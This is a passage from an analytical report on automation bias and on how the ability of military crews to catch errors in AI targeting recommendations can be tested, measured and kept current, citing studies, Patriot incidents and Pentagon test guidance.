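Cummings and Mitchell also report signs of automation bias in the group with the veto, which destroyed more cancelled targets than the two groups with intermediate levels of help. But each group had only three people, and the differences were not statistically significant. The group that armed and fired by hand also made more of these errors than the intermediate groups, even though its members could not leave the firing to the software. The experiment is therefore better evidence about workload than about vetoes.

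### When people do catch most mistakes

Other results are more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people reviewing default judgments, which courts issue when one side fails to respond. People working alone did worse than the assistant on every requirement they had to check. When they worked with it, they caught most of its wrong recommendations, and its good advice helped them more than its bad advice hurt them. On most requirements, people using the assistant did at least as well as the assistant alone.

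People may under-rely on machine advice more often than they over-rely on it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 systematic review which found that people rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, although this depended heavily on the context. In its examples, judges ignored helpful recommendations about bail, while doctors changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's incorrect ones.

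Another difference between the court study and the strike aircraft is that a court reviewer can compare each recommendation with documents in the file, whereas the aircraft's operator may have only the same hazy image that caused the classifier's error. People probably catch more errors when they have something independent to check against, and the Patriot crew had very little.

### Do trained people do better?

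Kahn and colleagues ran the aircraft identification task with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. This weakens the earlier survey's assumption that the public would perform this task much as military personnel would.

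The comparison doesn't establish that military education made the difference. Cadets volunteered for the study, and 45% of those invited completed it. The public survey also took place at least two years earlier, before many people had much experience with chatbots, so the cadets may have been more realistic about AI for reasons unrelated to West Point. The researchers describe the findings as limited. Answering a survey on a laptop is also very different from serving on a Patriot crew in the middle of the night.

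Experience helped in a civilian study too, but not enough. *AI Knows Best?* compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about teaching.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), professional knowledge reduced over-reliance on the AI but did not prevent it. When the AI displayed a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time, compared with 76% for the online group.

Results from students and online participants therefore apply only partly to trained crews. They show that people can abandon a correct judgement because a machine disagrees, and they help identify conditions that make this more likely, such as uncertainty and workload, but they don't provide an error rate for a safety case. Trained crews could do better or worse than these participants. They know their equipment and task better, which should help them. But the Patriot crews had been trained to trust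 their system, and equipment in service is usually right, whereas the advice in these experiments was often wrong.

### What helps a reviewer

One popular remedy is to make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Participants in both the robot and the aircraft experiments did this, and many still changed their minds. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so judging first may still help a little, but it clearly isn't enough. The record also lets an investigator see when a reviewer abandoned a correct answer.

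Explanations also help less than they seem to. *From Text to Trust* (2025) added a language model's analysis to an AI's predictions about people's incomes and about whether offenders would reoffend. The analysis did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, whether participants saw it all at once or in stages. In the study of tutors, highlighting relevant passages had no notable effect on over-reliance. An explanation can help only if it lets the reviewer tell good advice from bad, which a fluent argument for a wrong answer doesn't do.

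Statements about a system's reliability have a similar weakness. Horowitz and Kahn told some participants that the AI had undergone "extensive testing and training", and told others that it was still being tested. The first description made people roughly 2 percentage points more likely to switch. But it accompanied right and wrong advice alike, so it could not help anyone decide which advice to follow. A confidence score for each recommendation might help more, provided that low scores go with mistakes. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) describes the results of such changes to how AI advice is presented as mixed, and suggests shaping people's self-confidence instead.

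Extra decision support can worsen performance. In the drone experiment, one version of the display highlighted future periods when the operator was likely to be overloaded and suggested schedule changes. Under heavy workload, the people who used this version performed worst. They treated distant, uncertain predictions as if they were as likely as near ones, and spent their time asking for delays instead of dealing with the current task.

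Reducing the workload has better support. The evidence includes the rise in wrongful strikes and Cummings and Mitchell's observation that an overloaded operator who concentrated on two drones at a time did better than one who tried to watch all four. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. More time should also help, but only if something useful can happen in that time. A short wait would probably have given the Patriot crew a new classification, but an operator who spends the same time looking at an unchanged image may learn nothing.

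Training probably helps most when it includes the machine's failures. Hawley wants crews to practise on "tough cases" and to learn from experience when to trust the system. After 2003, the army added incidents like the two shootings to its courses and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training much, and it kept moving people out of these jobs before they became proficient. Hawley reported that similar errors were still occurring in tests by 2017, especially when events departed from the script.

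### Who takes the blame?

If people often miss a machine's errors, a rule that requires human oversight may do more to assign blame than to prevent harm. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Ben Green, who has studied policies on human oversight of government algorithms, argues that people are largely unable to do what such policies expect. The policies can then make a flawed system look acceptable.

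The F/A-18 case gives this criticism some support. An army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and attributed the board's view to hindsight. The director gave the order that led to the launch, so the board's position isn't absurd. But other people had chosen the automatic mode, the standby procedure and the training, and reprimanding the director would have corrected none of those choices.

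Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in their CSET report *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and better processes. They draw on accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and air defence, and recommend qualification standards to ensure that users understand a system. They also find that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, so training can't make up for a confusing interface. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, likewise argues that designers should consider accountability when they design interfaces.

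The critics and the reformers agree that putting a person at the controls is not enough. They disagree about whether the person can do the job, and the answer seems to depend on the job. Checking a court file against a list of requirements is feasible. Hawley doubts that anyone can stay vigilant through hours of inactivity and then make a sound decision within a minute, and he calls this unreasonable to expect. If he is right, better training would only partly answer the critics in cases like Patriot's.

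Giving people real control can also make a system less effective. After the F/A-18 shooting, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for that, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody found out how much harm the extra approval would have done.

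## How is human oversight tested before and after a system enters service?

Those experiments measured error rates on other tasks, mostly with civilians, so the strike aircraft's programme has to measure how its own crews perform with its own classifier. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing has focused on how well the equipment performs and not on how operators and equipment work together. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) points out that good technical scores may not carry over to operations.

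### Testing the crew and the machine together

Testers might put an ordinary crew in the real ground station for a night shift, with the same radio traffic, side duties and orders as on operations. Most of the strike proposals on the screen are sound, but a few are wrong, and the crew doesn't know when those will appear. In the fourth hour, the testers cut the data link just after the crew accepts a proposal. They restore it two minutes later and check whether the crew knows if the aircraft received the command.

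The choice of crew affects a test's result as much as the scenario does. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) passes on advice to assess training on representative personnel rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. An engineer who helped build a classifier already knows, for example, that it struggles with buses in haze, so testing with that engineer may not show whether ordinary operators would notice its errors.

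Testers then need several measures, because each can mislead on its own.

| Measure | One way to take it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Count the wrong proposals the crew rejects and the sound ones it accepts | A crew that rejects everything catches every error |
| Response time | Time the whole sequence, from the wrong proposal to the effect of the crew's command | An average hides the slowest responses |
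| Situation awareness | Pause the simulation, blank the screens and ask what the aircraft will do next | The pause itself makes the crew more attentive |
| Workload | Use ratings, heart rate or performance on a small second task | A bored operator reports a low workload and may still miss an alarm |
| Trust | Compare how often the crew accepts proposals with how often they are right | Answers to a questionnaire may not match what the crew does |

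Testers should compare trust with performance separately in each set of conditions, because a single average can hide overreliance in one of them. If the classifier's proposals are right 98% of the time in clear weather and 80% of the time in haze, a crew that accepts 97% of them in both is relying on it far too much in haze.

Testers also need to know why a crew made its choice. The Department of Defense warns that testers can learn little about other situations from a good outcome, or even a good decision, unless the reasons behind it were valid. A crew might reject a strike on a bus because the image froze, which would count as a catch but give no evidence of how the crew would handle the next bus. Testers could learn the reason by briefly interviewing the crew about each wrong proposal, but they should wait until the end of the shift so that they don't give away which proposals were wrong.

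The right test also depends on the operator's role. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers of a system with a human in the loop to focus on whether the interface communicates recommendations well enough for the operator to make an informed decision. For a system with a human on the loop, it advises them to test whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the operator, and whether the operator responds effectively. The advice for human-in-the-loop systems is too weak, because testers should also measure what operators decide at an approval step.

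In some designs, a person takes over from a learned model when a monitor flags the model's output as unreliable. Under the February guidebook, testers have to verify that the person's attention, fatigue, response time and bias won't undermine this arrangement, and test whether the handover is timely and reliable.

### What the American documents require

Pentagon instructions and manuals set requirements for programmes, and guidebooks explain how to meet them, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the binding requirements for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which takes place under realistic conditions with the people who will use the system. Developmental testing comes earlier and helps engineers find and fix problems.

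The two guidebooks are advisory and cover developmental testing. The one on AI-enabled systems also summarises a human-systems integration framework from CDAO, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. The framework divides the subject into 13 concepts, including workload, usability and "boundary awareness" (knowing where the system stops being reliable).

| Task | Status |
|---|---|
| Evaluate whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission | Required |
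| Evaluate whether users can predict the system's actions, including outside its expected limits | Required |
| Include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming in the test strategy | Required |
| Plan how to monitor the system, and set criteria that trigger new tests | Required |
| Measure situation awareness by more than users' own reports | Recommended |
| Check that users understand the system's messages during sudden peaks in workload | Recommended |
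| Compare users' trust with the system's performance in different conditions | Recommended |
| Submit a function allocation as part of the assurance case | Recommended |

The first requirement comes closest to a compulsory test of human oversight. It would apply to a crew that has to notice and reject a wrong strike proposal. However, the manual sets no pass mark, so a programme could report that crews caught 70% of wrong proposals and still comply. Officials would then have to decide whether 70% was good enough. Britain's JSP 936, by contrast, requires a function allocation.

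CDAO gives more specific advice about methods. It warns programmes not to promise proper measures of situation awareness unless they will have the resources to take them. It also acknowledges that there is no ready-made way to measure explanations or emergent behaviour, which appears only when the parts of a system interact. For emergent behaviour, it recommends "free-play" tests, in which crews and opponents can do things the testers did not script.

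The documents also differ in scope. The autonomous systems guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so it covers the strike aircraft but not the headquarters list of suspect vehicles. The manual defines an AI-enabled system broadly enough to cover both, but it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. A language model that ranks targets is therefore subject to the general operational testing rules in the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), but not to the manual's specific requirements on human oversight. This gap is serious because US forces have already used language models in targeting.

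The documents probably remain in force. In March 2026, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a web page of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), still listed the instruction and its manuals. In July, a CDAO page still linked to the human-systems framework. These pages are weak evidence, because an office can leave an outdated document on its website.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose crews stop each wrong proposal with probability *r*, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that they stop *n* wrong proposals in a row is *r*ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that *r* is at least 0.99, testers need enough trials that a crew with a rate of only 0.99 would get through them without a miss at most 5% of the time:

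0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1.

The answer is 299 trials without a miss. If the crews miss one, the testers need a larger trial to support the same claim.

| Share of wrong proposals stopped | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

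Before a test begins, testers should choose how many trials to run and how many misses to allow. If they keep adding trials until the figures look good, the confidence level no longer holds.

Good crews can also fail the smallest test. Crews that stop 99.9% of wrong proposals miss only a tenth as many as the target allows, but would still have about a 26% chance of failing by missing at least one in 299 trials. With 473 trials and one permitted miss, their chance of failing falls to about 8%. A programme limited to 299 trials may therefore reject a good design by bad luck.

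The assumption of independence is hard to meet because a crew that misses one wrong proposal will probably miss others. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per crew and *ρ* measures how alike each crew's results are. If 12 crews each face 25 wrong proposals and *ρ* is 0.1, the 300 trials count as only about 88 independent ones. Even with no misses, they would show only that crews stop at least about 97% of wrong proposals. More crews with fewer trials each would give better evidence, but crews are usually a programme's scarcest resource.

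The authority has to set the share of wrong proposals that crews must stop according to how many wrongful strikes it will tolerate. If the aircraft makes 1,000 wrong proposals over a campaign, crews that stop 99% of them still approve 10.

### Why testers plant errors, and how planting distorts the result

Waiting for real errors would take too long. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is wrong in service and a proposal arrives every minute. A crew would need to judge 299,000 proposals to see 299 wrong ones, which would take nearly 5,000 hours. If the testers plant errors so that one proposal in 20 is wrong, 5,980 proposals are enough. Judging them would take about 100 hours in total, which the 12 crews could share.

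Crews in the test meet a wrong proposal every 20 minutes, but in service they would meet one about every 17 hours. People searching for something tend to miss a larger share of cases when those cases are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A crew that has just caught three errors expects a fourth, but after two weeks without one, it has good reason to expect that the next proposal is sound. The test therefore probably overstates how well crews will do in service.

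One remedy is to vary the rate of planted errors, for example by planting them in 1 in 10 proposals for some crews, 1 in 50 for others and 1 in 200 for the rest. If the crews miss 1%, 2% and 4% of the errors respectively, the miss rate in service, where errors are rarer still, is probably above 4%. The 1-in-200 condition produces few errors per hour, so its estimate is the least certain even though it matters most. Testers should also report results for each crew's first error separately, because nothing has yet alerted the crew to expect one.

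Another option is to keep planting errors after the aircraft enters service. Operators would then keep expecting wrong proposals, so conditions in service would resemble those in the test. This could work well for a headquarters list, where a supervisor can remove a planted entry before anyone acts on it. On an armed aircraft, the designers would need a separate, well-tested barrier to ensure that a planted proposal the crew accepts never reaches the weapon. Planted proposals also take up time that a crew in combat may not have.

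Planted errors must also resemble the machine's own. The Department of Defense warns that artificial events inserted into a test may not capture the complexity of the real world. Testers can reduce this problem by running the classifier without a crew on a large set of labelled images and saving its mistakes. If it mislabels 1 in 100 civilian vehicles, 30,000 images of such vehicles would yield about 300 real errors to show to crews.

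That collection could still leave out the worst cases. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems explains that small changes in a learned model's input can cause sudden, large changes in its output, so an ordinary test plan may miss failures that occur between the conditions it covers. It suggests automated searches that use each result to choose the next test. Testers can then add the cases that cause failures, such as a bus with a ladder on its roof, to the crews' trial.

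Testers should also keep the planted cases secret by stopping one crew from telling the next that, for example, the bus with the ladder is a plant. The manual already applies this principle to software by requiring operational testers to hold back a set of test data that the developers never see.

### Keeping the evidence current

Testing before release can't find every problem. The Department of Defense notes that many failures with severe consequences are very rare, and recommends further tests after the armed forces accept a system. These include continuous monitoring, regular exercises with unusual cases, and "red teams" that try to make the system fail. The department admits that these tests can disrupt operations. It also suggests certifying a system task by task, much as people qualify for harder jobs as they train. The strike aircraft might first be certified for one desert road with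 one operator per aircraft, and for busier roads only after crews had shown they could supervise it there.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes this continuing work in its definition of assurance. Its proposal for US defence AI centres on a claim that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "throughout its lifecycle". A programme follows a written plan to prepare for assurance, establish it and maintain it. The declaration of assurance depends on the programme revalidating the system periodically or after particular events. On this view, evidence about an aircraft's crews stops being valid unless the programme keeps it up to date.

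The framework would also combine evidence from separate specialists in one argument. Kapusta and colleagues worry that a security team and a safety board can each approve a system while both overlook a weakness that spans their fields. The same could happen with human oversight if one team tests crews with the first version of a classifier while another releases the third. Whoever assembled the single argument would have to check which version the crews had used. However, the framework leaves the choice of methods to developers, and as a proposal it is not binding.

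Lugo and Davis found that the Pentagon's fast pathway for buying software gives weak guidance on retraining and declining performance. They recommend a special route for AI within the pathway and changes to the documents that programme offices already have to produce. Their table of the main documents these offices may use omits *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which requires criteria for retesting after release. The gap in guidance is therefore smaller than their table suggests, though it may be just as large in practice because an office working from a similar list could miss the requirement.

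### What to record in service

The programme should record the software version and how long the operator took, as well as each image, label and operator response. The share of proposals that operators reject is hard to interpret, because a fall from 2% to 1% in six months could mean that the classifier has improved or that the operators have stopped checking.

To tell these apart, independent analysts have to check a random sample of the proposals that operators accepted, using better information than the operators had, such as later images or reports from the ground. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of accepted proposals were wrong.

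The manual requires test organisations to document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment and to support ways of returning a system to an earlier version or safer mode. Incident reports should include near misses, as the repository proposed by the Senate committee would. Operators should be able to report that they accepted a bad recommendation without facing automatic punishment, or many will not report it.

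Monitoring has to cover people as well as software. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems warns that personnel often become less engaged as AI takes over their tasks, and advises programmes to consider evaluating both the personnel and the AI after release. A crew that passed its test may perform worse six months later, even with unchanged software, because the aircraft has made no mistakes in that time and the crew pays less attention. Britain also requires monitoring of AI in use, but a classifier's accuracy figures alone would not show this decline in the crew's performance.

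### When does an update invalidate the evidence about the crew?

An update can improve the software and still make the whole system worse. Suppose the old classifier makes 100 wrong proposals in every 10,000, and crews miss 5% of them, so 5 get through. The new version makes only 40 wrong proposals, but they are unfamiliar and crews miss 20% of them, so 8 get through. The update reduces the number that get through only if crews miss fewer than 12.5% of the new errors, and testing the classifier alone can't show whether they do.

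The programme doesn't need to repeat every crew trial after each update, because it can first run both versions on the same images and compare their mistakes. If the old version also made 35 of the new version's 40 errors, the earlier trials still give some evidence about those 35, and the crews need new trials on the other 5. They may also need a wider check, since operators become less watchful when a classifier makes fewer errors.

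| Change | What happens to the evidence about crews |
|---|---|
| Security fix that leaves proposals and timing unchanged | Still holds, if software tests confirm that nothing else changed |
| Retrained classifier with similar errors | Mostly holds, after a small trial |
| Retrained classifier with new kinds of error | Does not cover the new errors |
| New confidence score or different alarm threshold | Needs new trials of trust and response time |
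| One operator supervises three aircraft instead of one | No longer supports the claim |
| Move from desert roads to a town | No longer supports the claim |

A programme should agree on such a table before the system is released. Otherwise the people who want an update in service will also decide whether it needs testing. In an emergency, a commander might reasonably accept an untested update that corrects a dangerous fault, but the programme should then treat the crews' miss rate as unknown until it has run the trials.

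If a supplier releases a new model every two weeks and a crew trial takes three weeks, the evidence will always be out of date. The programme can release updates less often, or use small trials to look for large drops in performance. If the crew catches all 59 wrong proposals in a small trial, the testers can still claim a detection rate of 95%, but no longer 99%.

### Cuts to the office that checks the tests

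Each armed service has an agency that runs its operational tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these tests and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. For programmes on its oversight list, the director's office approves test plans and any exceptions to *DoD Manual 5000.101*.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require, and that these slowed weapons delivery. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. It then proposed a further cut to the office for fiscal 2027.

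Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that such a small staff might be unable to oversee critical programmes adequately. An independent office is more likely than the services' own test agencies to question a convenient result, because the services want the weapons. The Pentagon can answer that those agencies still run the tests and that a second review takes time.

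The cuts did not repeal any of the manual's requirements, but they may change how closely anyone checks compliance. This is especially so for human oversight, where the manual sets no pass mark and much depends on the reviewer's judgement. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a test strategy has a section on human-machine teaming, but needs time to go through the trial itself to find out that the planted errors were all easy, or that every crew had been told to expect them.
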